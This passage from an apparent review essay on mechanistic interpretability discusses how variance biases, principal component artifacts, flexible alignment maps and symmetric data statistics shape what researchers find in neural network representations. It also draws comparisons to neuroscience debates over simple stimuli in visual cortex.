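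In the final hidden layer, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard feature for about 5%, but the network uses both in the same way, by computing a weighted sum of the activations for each answer. If the two values of a balanced yes/no feature lie a distance d apart, the feature contributes (d/2)² to the variance, so a tenfold difference in variance means the distances differ by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The hard feature's two values are therefore about a third as far apart as the easy feature's, which is still far enough for the network to separate them every time.

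Common tools use variance as a measure of importance. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the data vary most, then repeatedly finds the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance. On a plot of the first two components, the network's activations formed two neat clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, with the values of the hard feature mixed together in both. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one. Recovering the hard feature took at least four components, and adding more easy features to the task moved it to even later components. Someone who didn't know about the hard feature could reasonably have concluded that the network computed only the easy one.

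The study found two reasons why the easy feature accounted for more variance than the hard one, and one was the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, and the variance that feature accounted for kept growing while the network was still learning the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

The other cause is that there are several ways to encode a nonlinear feature. To compute whether exactly one of X and Y is true, a network can first work out "at least one" and "both", or it can work out "only X" and "only Y":

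| X, Y | At least one, both | Only X, only Y | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The first method loses the difference between the two middle rows and the second loses the difference between the top and bottom rows, so no formula can convert one encoding into the other. A network that mixes such methods spreads the hard feature's variance over several patterns, and an analysis of the final answer alone misses some of it. Lampinen and colleagues therefore also counted variance from every possible pattern of the four relevant inputs. A large gap remained, but it disappeared when they also trained on the hard feature first.

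Transformers and image networks showed similar biases. Features that were rarer in the training data, or that came later in a transformer's output, also tended to account for less variance. Simple features usually dominate, but a researcher can't assume they do in a particular network. One type of image network favored shape over color, although color was easier to learn, and some networks trained with dropout ended up slightly favoring the hard feature.

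These biases also distort comparisons between networks. A common method, which Koepke and colleagues used on images and captions, correlates the distances between inputs in one network with the distances between the same inputs in another. By this measure, a network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. In some cases, two networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy tasks.

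In *Representation biases* (2025), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues apply this to the evidence that different models converge. The models may mainly agree on their easiest features, which would dominate any comparison whether or not they matter most. The paper also considers the more optimistic possibility that efficiency and learning really do favor certain representations.

A system can compute with variables that an observer can't decode from its internal states. Homomorphic encryption, for example, computes on encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces another encrypted result, and decrypting that result gives what the ordinary computation would have produced. A program running this way could add numbers or follow a chain of reasoning while its internal states looked like noise to anyone without the key. The example shows only that such a system is possible, and the method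 is too slow for many practical uses. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar inefficiency may push brains and neural networks toward simpler formats.

They worry that a whole field could develop a "streetlight effect" by concentrating on features that give strong signals and ignoring weaker ones that also matter. The effect would be worse if the easiest features to detect were also the easiest to interpret. The streetlight effect Casper described came from the choice of task, but this one would remain even if researchers chose their tasks at random.

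### Waves and circles from smooth data

Principal component analysis can also produce misleading patterns. In 2023 the neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn showed that it turns smoothly varying data into waves even when nothing in the data oscillates. In a commentary on Shinn's work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) warn that the method picks out particular statistical features of the data, which may not match the most intuitive explanation.

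The waves follow from the mathematics. Suppose seven items lie on a ring, and the similarity c of two items depends only on how many steps apart they are. Then for any whole number k,

Σⱼ c(i − j) · cos(2πkj/7) = λₖ · cos(2πki/7),

where the sum runs over all seven items. Multiplying the table of similarities by a wave gives back the same wave, only scaled by λₖ. That is the condition a pattern has to meet to be a principal component, so the components are waves whatever the items are. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives a similar result for physical systems that look the same from every point on a grid.

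In a hypothetical network, each day of the week has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the days next to it, 0.2 with days two steps away and 0.1 with days three steps away. On a plot of the first two principal components, the days form a perfect circle in calendar order. But the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ are about 1.35, 0.54 and 0.30, each shared by two dimensions, so the circle holds only 62% of the variance. The other 38% lies in four dimensions that the plot leaves out. Many other sets of similarities that fall with distance would produce an equally perfect circle.

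When items form a sequence, such as years, the first principal component is roughly half a cosine wave and the second is roughly a full one. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second against the first gives an arch. High-dimensional random walks also produce such curves.

A curve of this kind may still be informative, because it appears only if the network treats neighboring items as similar. But the plot alone can't show that the encoding has only two dimensions or that the network computes with the curve. The evidence for the weekday circle is better, because Engels and colleagues also intervened on it. For curves known only from a plot, researchers could run the same analysis on equally smooth random data to see how much of the shape smoothness alone produces.

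### Maps that fit almost any algorithm

Distributed alignment search seems safer because it tests a proposed algorithm with interventions. It uses an alignment map, a reversible function that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. Researchers can then swap a variable's value and translate the result back into activations. The map is normally a rotation, which is linear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, and a few further assumptions hold, every network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task. The most important of these assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that every layer can lead to every possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

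The reason is much the same as with the nonlinear probe that computed an exclusive-or. If the activations still identify the input, a flexible map can compute what the algorithm would do with that input, then produce activations that lead to the required answer. The map then implements the algorithm itself, and the network only has to pass information along.

Sutter and colleagues tested whether Pythia models implement a simple algorithm for the indirect-object task. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible map between model and algorithm, interventions matched the algorithm on 100% of test examples in untrained models of every size. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map fit it almost perfectly throughout training. Linear maps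 came close only once the model was fully trained, and their success roughly tracked the model's performance on the task.

The theorem proves that a map exists but doesn't guarantee that researchers can find it from limited data. In another experiment, one proposed algorithm stayed at about 50% even with a flexible map, possibly because the map was still too small. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be. A linear map is a meaningful test if the network encodes the variables linearly, but it may miss variables encoded in other ways. A very flexible map can succeed even on a network that has learned nothing.

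Researchers who sensibly choose linear maps can therefore confirm only fairly tidy encodings. If a network uses the right variables but encodes them messily, the search fails, and the failure looks the same as if the researchers had proposed the wrong algorithm.

### What a successful intervention leaves open

Defenders of tidy findings often reply that interventions settle the matter. Interventions can at least show that a network uses a feature. Lampinen and colleagues showed this for both the easy and the hard feature in their small network by adding or subtracting the average difference between activations with and without each feature. They could flip every answer for one feature without changing any for the other, unless they made an extremely large change. Flipping the answers for the hard feature took a smaller change, as its smaller variance would suggest.

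But the researchers knew to look for both features. Someone who had found only the easy feature could have flipped it on every input without learning that the other existed. As *Representation biases* points out, researchers usually choose what to intervene on with tools such as regression, clustering and principal component analysis, so their interventions also miss whatever those tools overlook.

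Strong interventions can also hide other mechanisms. Suppose a network decides between yes and no by adding up the outputs of ten rules, each worth +1 or −1. Adding 20 to one rule's output will always produce a yes, which makes that rule look like the whole mechanism even though it is only one of ten equally weighted rules. Deleting a part can instead make it look unimportant if the network has a backup, a problem that work cited by Méloux and colleagues calls the "hydra effect".

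An intervention is more convincing when researchers have less freedom to adjust it. Korznikov and colleagues trained a mask to choose which dictionary entries to swap, and Sutter and colleagues trained an entire map, so in both cases the fitting itself could have produced part of the result. The Othello interventions with "mine" and "yours" added a fixed vector for each square, and this had the expected effect across many positions. That is good evidence that the network uses a representation of the board, but it doesn't rule out the many local rules that researchers found later.

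Researchers can check whether they have missed anything by keeping only what they found, removing the rest, and seeing which behaviors survive. In Lampinen's network, keeping two principal components preserved one answer and destroyed the other, so the omission was obvious to anyone who checked both. *Representation biases* therefore recommends describing a system's behavior as completely as possible, which is simple for a network with two outputs but very hard for a chatbot.

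### What the checks cost

Running a control task takes little more than guessing the shortcut and training another probe. Comparing probes with those on 20 random copies of the model also takes fairly little compute, because the copies don't need training. Sparse autoencoders take more. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of theirs for about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor, so 20 random comparisons would take about 240 hours for one layer, or 6,240 for all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. But a single random baseline takes only 12 hours and can show that a score fails to separate learned structure from chance.

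Random baselines don't require ground truth, so researchers can use them just as well in messy domains. But they can lead researchers to dismiss a real finding. In Lampinen's network, a linear probe could decode the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy before any training, because the random layers passed it along. Compared with that baseline, decoding the feature from the trained network would have provided almost no evidence that the network used it, although interventions showed that it did.

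Checks for missing features are the hardest to apply outside tasks with known structure. Lampinen and colleagues could measure how much of the hard feature their tools missed only because they had defined it themselves and could list every pattern of its four inputs. In a messy domain, the plots, probes and interventions could all miss a weak, complicated feature without anyone noticing.

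## Which properties of data and training make a representation tidy

Researchers can't check an explanation against ground truth in a messy domain, but they might be able to use theory to predict what kind of representation to expect there. If they knew which properties of data and training lead to tidy representations, they could look for those properties directly. They could also test the critics' premise that tasks with knowable structure produce tidy representations more often than other tasks do. The premise is plausible if the properties that let people write a structure down also lead networks to encode it neatly.

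### How word counts can produce a circle

The best-developed theory explains the circles and curves that language models form for months, years and places. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace these shapes to how often words occur near each other. If Pᵢ is the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j occur close together, the association between them is

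Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

The association is zero if the words occur together as often as they would by chance, and 0.5 if they occur together about 1.7 times that often.

The theory applies to word embedding models, which are simple language models that give each word one list of numbers regardless of context. Earlier work had shown that such a model in effect finds the eigenvectors of the table of associations. An eigenvector here is a set of numbers, one per word, that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the numbers are scaled. Each eigenvector supplies one dimension of the embedding. With the eigenvector scaled to length 1, a word's coordinate in that dimension is its number in the eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue, so eigenvectors with large eigenvalues contribute most to the embedding.

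For families of words such as the months, Karkada and colleagues assume that association depends only on distance along a latent variable, in this case the time of year. January and February, for instance, occur together about as often as November and December. To see what follows, put the months at equal angles around a ring and multiply the table by the wave cos(kθ). For a month at angle θ, the two months at distance δ on either side have the same association c(δ) with it. Together they contribute

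c(δ)·cos(k(θ + δ)) + c(δ)·cos(k(θ − δ)) = 2c(δ)·cos(kδ)·cos(kθ).

The right-hand side is the original wave, cos(kθ), times a number that is the same for every month. Summing over all distances gives another multiple of the wave, so the wave is an eigenvector. The same argument shows that sin(kθ) is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. A cosine and a sine of equal size, plotted against each other, trace out a circle.

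Principal component analysis turns smooth data into waves for the same reason. But here the model itself arranges the words in a circle, so the circle isn't just a by-product of the plot.

Four seasons make a small invented example. Suppose each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the seasons next to it and 0.2 with the opposite one, so that every row of the table is a shifted copy of (1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5). The table has these eigenvectors:

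| Pattern | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Cosine | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sine | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Alternating | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |

Subtracting the average position, or centering, removes the constant pattern. The equal pair then puts winter at (0.63, 0), spring at (0, 0.63), summer at (−0.63, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.63). The seasons lie in order around a circle that accounts for 89% of the variance. The alternating pattern raises winter and summer by 0.22 and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount, which bends the circle into a saddle shape.

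In a second example, only two of four words are related. Each word has an association of 1 with itself, the related pair has an association of 0.8, and all other entries are 0. After centering, the eigenvalues are 1.4, 1.0 and 0.2, so no two are equal. In the two dimensions with the largest eigenvalues, the related words share one corner of a triangle and the other two words take a corner each, so the four words don't form a circle. Both examples fit into three dimensions because any four points do. Simple tasks in neuroscience also limit dimensionality in this way.

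Symmetry alone doesn't keep the number of dimensions low. If twelve words each have an association of 1 with themselves and 0 with all the others, the table of associations is perfectly symmetric, since every word is related to the rest in the same way. But after centering, the table has eleven eigenvalues of 1, and no plane holds more than 2/11 (18%) of the variance. A low-dimensional encoding also requires associations that extend well beyond the nearest neighbors.

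Karkada and colleagues found that association between months or years falls off roughly exponentially with distance. For many evenly spaced dates on a ring, the eigenvalue of the nth pair of waves is then proportional to

1 / (1 + σ²π²n²),

where σ is the distance over which association falls to about 37% of its starting value, measured in half-years. If σ is half a year, the first circle holds 59% of the variance. If it is 18 days, the first circle holds only 20%. The share can never exceed 61%, so even in the best case the familiar circle leaves out more than a third of the variance.

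Years lie on a line with two ends instead of a ring. The eigenvectors are still waves, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles. Those with the largest eigenvalues change slowly over the whole period and give a smooth open curve, while the faster ones add ripples in further dimensions. These predictions closely matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of a large language model. For the 48 contiguous US states, which are unevenly spaced, Karkada and colleagues had to compute the patterns numerically, and the match was looser, though the main dimensions again varied slowly across the map.

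The theory also explains why linear probes can easily read dates and coordinates. A weighted sum of slow and fast waves can approximate a straight line, and the approximation improves as the probe uses more waves. Karkada and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/r for years and 1/√r for maps, where r is the number of dimensions the probe can use. This is why a probe can recover a rough map from word counts alone.

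### Why the circle survives when the evidence for it is deleted

If the circle came only from sentences that mention two months, removing those sentences should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues deleted every association between months from a table for 25,000 words of Wikipedia, then built an embedding with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in calendar order. (They left out May, which has other meanings.)

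The reason is that many other words depend on the time of year. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose each seasonal word i is most common at some time tᵢ, so that its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i)·[1 + g(t − tᵢ)],

where g is largest at zero and falls off on either side. Averaging over the year gives an association between any two seasonal words that depends only on how far apart their peaks are. The whole seasonal vocabulary therefore has the symmetry that the theory needs, and the months are just twelve of its members.

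The largest eigenvalues of this bigger table grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. With 1,000 of them, the table has a million entries, and deleting the associations between months changes only 144. The main patterns hardly change, so they still place the months where they were. An embedding with as many dimensions as words would have reproduced the deleted associations as missing, so the circle survives because the model has to compress the table into fewer dimensions. In a further test, a handful of strongly seasonal words restored the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not.

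So the circle reflects a variable that affects a large part of ordinary text, not just the twelve words that researchers tested, which supports the reply that tidy findings are real. The theory still has gaps. It describes words with fixed embeddings, while language models change a word's activations to suit the context. For instance, it doesn't explain how the months' representations become more circular from layer to layer when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month. Related work accounts for yes/no attributes, such as the difference between "king" and "queen", but Karkada and colleagues say that the geometry of hierarchies remains unexplained.

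### Chords and stars

Shifting every month by the same amount is only one way to rearrange words without changing their associations. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries. A collection of rearrangements is called a group if it includes the combination of any two and the reverse of each. A group's irreducible representations are, roughly, the smallest sets of patterns that its rearrangements mix only among themselves. Shifting a ring turns a cosine into a mixture of a cosine and a sine of the same frequency, so on a ring these sets are pairs of waves. Storan and colleagues prove that if a group's rearrangements leave the table of associations unchanged, the embedding consists of patterns from that group's irreducible representations.

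The first test of this used the months of the year and 17 million tokens of Wikipedia. Distance in the calendar accounted for 87% of the variation in the months' associations. The predicted positions matched the learned ones with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.35 with shuffled labels.

The second family was the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. Musicians can transpose a chord, which moves all its notes up or down together, or invert it, which swaps major and minor. How often two chords occurred together depended mostly on how they were related by these moves. A co-occurrence table constrained to depend only on this relation had 19 distinct values instead of 300, yet captured 82% of the variation. None of 2,000 random relabelings of the chords captured nearly as much. In the main plane of the embedding, the chords formed the circle of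 fifths, a standard diagram of music theory, with a similarity of 0.98 to the prediction. A small transformer trained on chord sequences had the same arrangement, with a similarity of 0.91.

The star example is more revealing because the theory corrected an earlier finding of a tidy representation. Berdnikov and Liokumovich reported in 2026 that language models represent 188 stars and constellations on a sphere, much as they appear in the sky. A sphere needs three dimensions. If associations depend only on the angle between two objects, the theory predicts that these three are the first in a longer series of patterns called spherical harmonics, the sphere's equivalent of waves of increasing frequency on a ring. Five second-degree patterns should follow the first three, then seven third-degree patterns.

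Storan and colleagues reanalyzed the published activations and found the degrees in the predicted order in five of the seven models. In Mistral Large 2, the first four components were mostly first-degree, though one of them largely separated stars from constellations, and the next four were mostly second-degree. The angle between objects accounted for only about half of the variation in how similar their activations were, so the fit was far from exact. But the sphere is clearly only the coarsest part of the encoding. It takes three dimensions, while including everything up to the third degree takes 15.

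They also looked for the pattern in text, using only the four of 24 astronomy books in which objects close together in the sky also tended to occur together on the page. They selected books because many astronomy books are organized by mythology or famous constellations. In the four books, the predicted positions matched with a similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. But the Wikipedia sample, 130 times as large, showed almost no correlation between closeness in the sky and closeness in the text.

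Storan and colleagues acknowledge that they chose all three families of words because their statistics are symmetric, and that the statistics of many other families won't be. The theory therefore lets critics state the task filter more precisely. Researchers who study calendars, maps and color wheels are choosing the families of words for which the theory predicts neat geometry.

### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

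In text, symmetry is approximate and comes from the way people write. In modular addition it is exact and is part of the task, because adding 1 to either number moves the answer one step around the clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how small transformers do this. For a frequency k, the network represents a number a by the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/113. It combines the angles x and y of the two inputs with identities such as

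cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y,

then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

The score is highest when c is the correct remainder, which is 17 for 60 + 70 = 130. With k = 1, the answer 17 scores 1 and 18 scores 0.998, so the two are very hard to distinguish. With k = 40, the score for 18 drops to −0.61, but other wrong answers score close to 1. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* compares using several values of k to doing the same sum on several clocks that turn at different speeds, where only the correct answer gets a top score on every clock.

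Whether a network learns this method depends on its training. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) uses one transformer's training run on division modulo 97 as an example. The transformer got at least 99% of its training examples right within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on new examples stayed near 0% for tens of thousands of steps and reached 99% only after about 79,000. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the trigonometric structure grows gradually during the plateau and that the network removes its memorized answers afterward.

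According to Barez and colleagues, one explanation of grokking is that a memorizing circuit competes with a generalizing one, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favors the more efficient of the two. This account correctly predicted that networks can also lose the general solution after learning it. Other researchers could produce or prevent grokking by changing the size of the initial weights. With the same data and task structure, a researcher would find a memorized table if they stopped training early and waves if they trained longer.

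### Clocks, pizzas and a disc

Later in 2023, *The Clock and the Pizza* argued that some networks solve the task differently. Instead of adding the angles, they add the two points on the circle as vectors:

(cos x + cos y, sin x + sin y) = 2cos((x − y)/2) · (cos((x + y)/2), sin((x + y)/2)).

The direction of the result gives half the sum of the angles, which later layers can use. The length of the result depends on how far apart the inputs are, and is close to zero if they lie on opposite sides of the circle. The results therefore fill a disc, the "pizza", instead of lying on the rim like the numbers on a clock. The finding seemed to count against universality, because similar networks had apparently learned different algorithms from the same data.

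In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) concluded that the difference between "clock" and "pizza" networks was mostly in the analysis. They studied all the neurons that share a frequency as a group. In the first layer after attention, these groups formed a disc in both kinds of network, including a clock and a pizza downloaded from the original study, and two dimensions held more than 99% of the variance. They argue that the pure clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. When a network received the two numbers side by side instead of added together, the disc became a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) spread evenly over four dimensions. The network's design therefore changed how many dimensions the same task took up.

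*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the shared method at a higher level, as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, a number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5 must be 8. On a clock with 59 hours, neurons with frequency 15 that respond to one number also respond to numbers about four steps away, because 59/15 is about 3.9. Each group of neurons narrows down the answer differently, and together the groups identify it.

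All these descriptions are tidy, but researchers have repeatedly revised them, even though the task is one of the best understood in the field. Researchers are similarly uncertain about the helical encodings of numbers in language models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposed a trigonometric step but could not isolate it.

### Other groups, and why training finds waves

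Researchers have had a similar dispute over harder groups, such as the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. The network receives two shuffles and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that networks translate each shuffle into a matrix from an irreducible representation and multiply the matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) found no sign of such multiplication in the networks it studied. Those networks seemed to use cosets, which are sets such as "all shuffles that put the ace on top", and to score answers higher when they share many of these sets with the correct result.

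The two accounts are hard to tell apart because counting shared cosets gives scores that correlate with those from matrix multiplication. Apparent evidence for matrix multiplication could therefore come from a network that never multiplies matrices. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) later described another circuit and used formal proofs to check that account.

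More recent work tries to explain why training finds these patterns. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) had linked them to solutions that separate right answers from wrong ones by the widest margin. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyze the training process itself. They prove that in a two-layer network whose neurons square their inputs, each neuron almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation, which for clock addition means a single frequency. They also prove that for groups like the clock, whichever representation starts out dominant in a neuron suppresses the rest. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the selection as a lottery. In *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), networks learn the representations one at a time, starting with those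 that matter most in the encoding of the inputs.

The result from He and colleagues also bears on the argument that networks become tidy because they have to generalize. Their network trains on every possible pair, so it never has to generalize to a new one, but the waves still appear. In that setting, an exactly symmetric task and the way training adjusts the weights are enough to produce them.

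It is less clear how far this extends. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training need not find waves just because they can solve modular addition, and tries to derive them from the statistics of the training data instead of assuming them. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, shows that training can fail to select a frequency. In the counterexample, a single ReLU neuron either stops responding to anything or memorizes one cell of the addition table. Its weights end up spread evenly over all frequencies, with less than 2% on each for a 113-hour clock. This shows that a symmetric task doesn't force every neuron to be tidy, but it doesn't show that larger networks fail, because one neuron can't learn the whole task.

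### Two networks that draw the same skull

The strongest evidence that nameable structure can have an untidy representation comes from *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025), which studies networks that draw an image by taking each pixel's position and outputting its color. The first network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose images they liked and an evolutionary algorithm mutated and combined the networks behind them. Kumar and colleagues converted this network into an equivalent one with ordinary layers. They then trained a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent. The two networks' images are practically identical.

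Because position is the only input, plotting a neuron's activation at every position produces an image that shows everything the neuron does. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the images show irregular patches for 12 layers and become symmetric only at the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network opens the mouth and changing another closes an eye, while changing single weights in the trained network distorts the whole image.

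Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it handles the two sides of the skull separately, and entangled, because changing one feature disturbs others. They hypothesize that conventional training toward a fixed goal tends to produce such representations, including in large models. The evidence for large models is much weaker and comes mostly from behavior. For example, GPT-3 could add up pencils and pens but not chickens and ducks. GPT-4 could do both, but Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether its internals had become unified or it had just learned more cases.

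Kumar and colleagues still found disorder in the trained network when they looked along directions other than its individual neurons. They examined principal components and changed the weights in random directions. Standard ReLU networks were disordered too, so the cause is not just the unusual mix of functions in Picbreeder's neurons.

It is harder to say which difference between the networks matters. Evolution started with small networks and added parts gradually, while gradient descent worked on a fixed design and couldn't reproduce the image on Picbreeder's original wiring. In an older experiment, the same evolutionary algorithm produced bloated networks when it had to match a target image, which suggests that having a fixed target matters more than the algorithm. Changing the weights one by one is also a biased test because it favors Picbreeder's networks. Picbreeder's visitors saw mutated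 versions of each image and kept the appealing ones, so they indirectly selected networks in which small changes to the weights have sensible effects.

The skull is also a single image, and the network's training data included every pixel. The example therefore doesn't refute the argument that networks learn compact structure when they have to handle new cases. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a network trained on many skulls might learn that skulls are symmetric.

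### What follow-up studies changed

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's human visitors with AI models. The skull the models evolved was much less fractured than the one from gradient descent, but its weights didn't correspond to features such as an opening mouth. The skulls and the network designs also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause either.

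In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept gradient descent but changed the network. When they preserved the evolved network's sparse wiring and retrained the other weights, they got partly symmetric internal patterns. They also took densely wired networks and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others, which in one case cut 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer patterns. They scored networks by the share of weights they could nudge while a vision-language model still recognized the object. Networks pruned to the same size in other ways scored zero. The score also peaked at an intermediate depth that differed from image to image.

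The score is crude, since a weight that has no effect on the image would also pass. But these results suggest that gradient descent can find tidier solutions if the network's design favors them. The method also worked on images outside Picbreeder, though less well on natural scenes with varied backgrounds, which is consistent with the concern that messier data produces messier representations.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether the difference has practical effects by repeatedly training networks to change a pattern on part of the input and then change it back. The tidy networks, which were evolved or built by hand, damaged the rest of the pattern much less than networks trained from scratch did. However, these changes, such as making both arms of y = |x| steeper, suited the tidy networks' structure. Changes that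 were too large or broke the symmetry ruined their advantage.

Sheppard and colleagues added a second network that learns to compress the first one's activations, and penalized the first network when they were hard to compress. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more regular internal patterns. On division modulo 97, a transformer with the best version of this penalty reached 99% accuracy on new examples in about a twelfth as many steps as one with weight decay alone. Stanley is an author of both these papers and of the original one, so independent replications would help. Still, the skull, butterfly and division results all suggest that training can change how tidy a representation is even when the task stays the same.

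### Is nameable structure also tidy?

The property that makes a task's structure easy for people to describe is often the same one that makes a network's representation tidy. The time of year is easy to name because many things change smoothly and predictably with it, and the same smooth change concentrates the associations between words in a few large eigenvalues. When a task has a symmetry, one rule covers many cases, which shortens both the researcher's description and, with suitable training, the network's solution.

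A task's structure can be fully known without being simple. An extreme example is a random table of answers, which a network could only memorize. A list of who composed which opera is a milder example. Tasks with known structure therefore don't have to favor tidy representations, but the popular ones probably do, because researchers have mostly chosen tasks with strong regularities, such as clocks, calendars, maps and board games in which the same rule applies at every square. Comparing symmetric and irregular tasks that are equally well understood would show how much of the tidiness comes from the symmetry.

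Karkada and colleagues' argument also applies to latent variables that have no name, because the variable only has to affect many words smoothly. A network trained on ordinary text could have neat curves for variables that nobody has thought to look for.

Naming such a variable may be harder than finding it, because the same data can support several tidy descriptions. Lehman and Stanley point out that between −1 and 1, the function y = |x| is identical to one section of a repeating triangular wave. One network might represent it as two straight arms that can become steeper, and another as a wave whose frequency can change. Both representations are tidy and fit the data equally well. A researcher who expected the two arms could mistake the wave for disorder.

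Researchers can use the eigenvalues to look for structure without naming it first, though they still have to choose the words. In Storan and colleagues' data on months, the four largest eigenvalues came in two nearly equal pairs, which hinted at a ring before anyone used the order of the calendar. Researchers could compute the same table for words that people use when they judge arguments or describe intentions. The theory would predict a low-dimensional encoding in a word embedding model if a few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest, and a high-dimensional one if they were all similar.

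## How neuroscience dealt with simple tasks and simple activity

Neuroscientists showed animals simple pictures or taught them simple tasks, recorded from a small number of neurons, and often found activity that was easy to describe. Long before large language models existed, they disagreed about how much of that simplicity came from the brain and how much from the experiments.

### Bars, gratings and natural scenes

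A well-known exchange in 2005 was about V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Researchers had studied V1 for 40 years, mostly by showing animals spots, bars and striped patterns called gratings. This work led to the standard model, in which a neuron fires more when part of the image more closely matches one or two templates, such as a bright bar at a particular angle.

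Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated that as much as 85% of what V1 does was still unexplained. The figure combines two fractions. In *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?* (2004), Olshausen estimated that researchers had adequately sampled only about 40% of neurons, mainly because electrodes tend to find neurons that fire often. In his part of *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini and colleagues, 2005), a review whose contributors disagreed with one another, he wrote that standard models explain 30–40% of the variation in the sampled neurons' responses to natural scenes. Multiplying the two fractions gives an explained share of 12–16%. This rough estimate counts every missed neuron as unexplained, though some may fit the standard model.

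Olshausen also argued that simple stimuli can't reveal how a nonlinear system works, because its response to a combination doesn't follow from its responses to the parts. Testing every stimulus is impossible, since a patch of 8 × 8 pixels with 64 shades of gray already allows 2³⁸⁴ images, more than 10¹⁰⁰. Researchers therefore have to guess which images matter, and Olshausen's guess was natural scenes. He also wrote that editorial pressure can lead people to "make a tidy picture out of data that may actually be quite messy".

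Jack Gallant's part of the review reported that, after allowing for noise, a fairly standard model predicted about 40% of the variation in V1 responses during simulated natural vision, and less than about 10% in V4, a later visual area. A model fitted to one type of stimulus also predicted responses to that type better than responses to other types. But the patterns that excited a neuron were similar for gratings and natural images, and mostly the inhibitory patterns changed. Researchers had therefore learned something real but incomplete about these neurons from gratings.

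*In praise of artifice* (Rust and Movshon, 2005) defended artificial stimuli, mainly on the grounds that they let a researcher change one feature at a time. The parts of a natural image are correlated in complicated ways, so when a neuron fires, a researcher can't easily tell whether it responded to one feature or to another that usually accompanies it.

By 2005 researchers had added five mechanisms to the old model: extra templates, adjustment to brightness and contrast, adaptation to recent stimulation, suppression by the surroundings, and a realistic process for producing spikes. According to Rust and Movshon, researchers found all five with synthetic stimuli and none with natural ones. The poor predictions for natural scenes came from testing versions of the old model that left these mechanisms out. Rust and Movshon wanted researchers to test models on natural scenes, then return to synthetic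 stimuli to find out why a model had failed.

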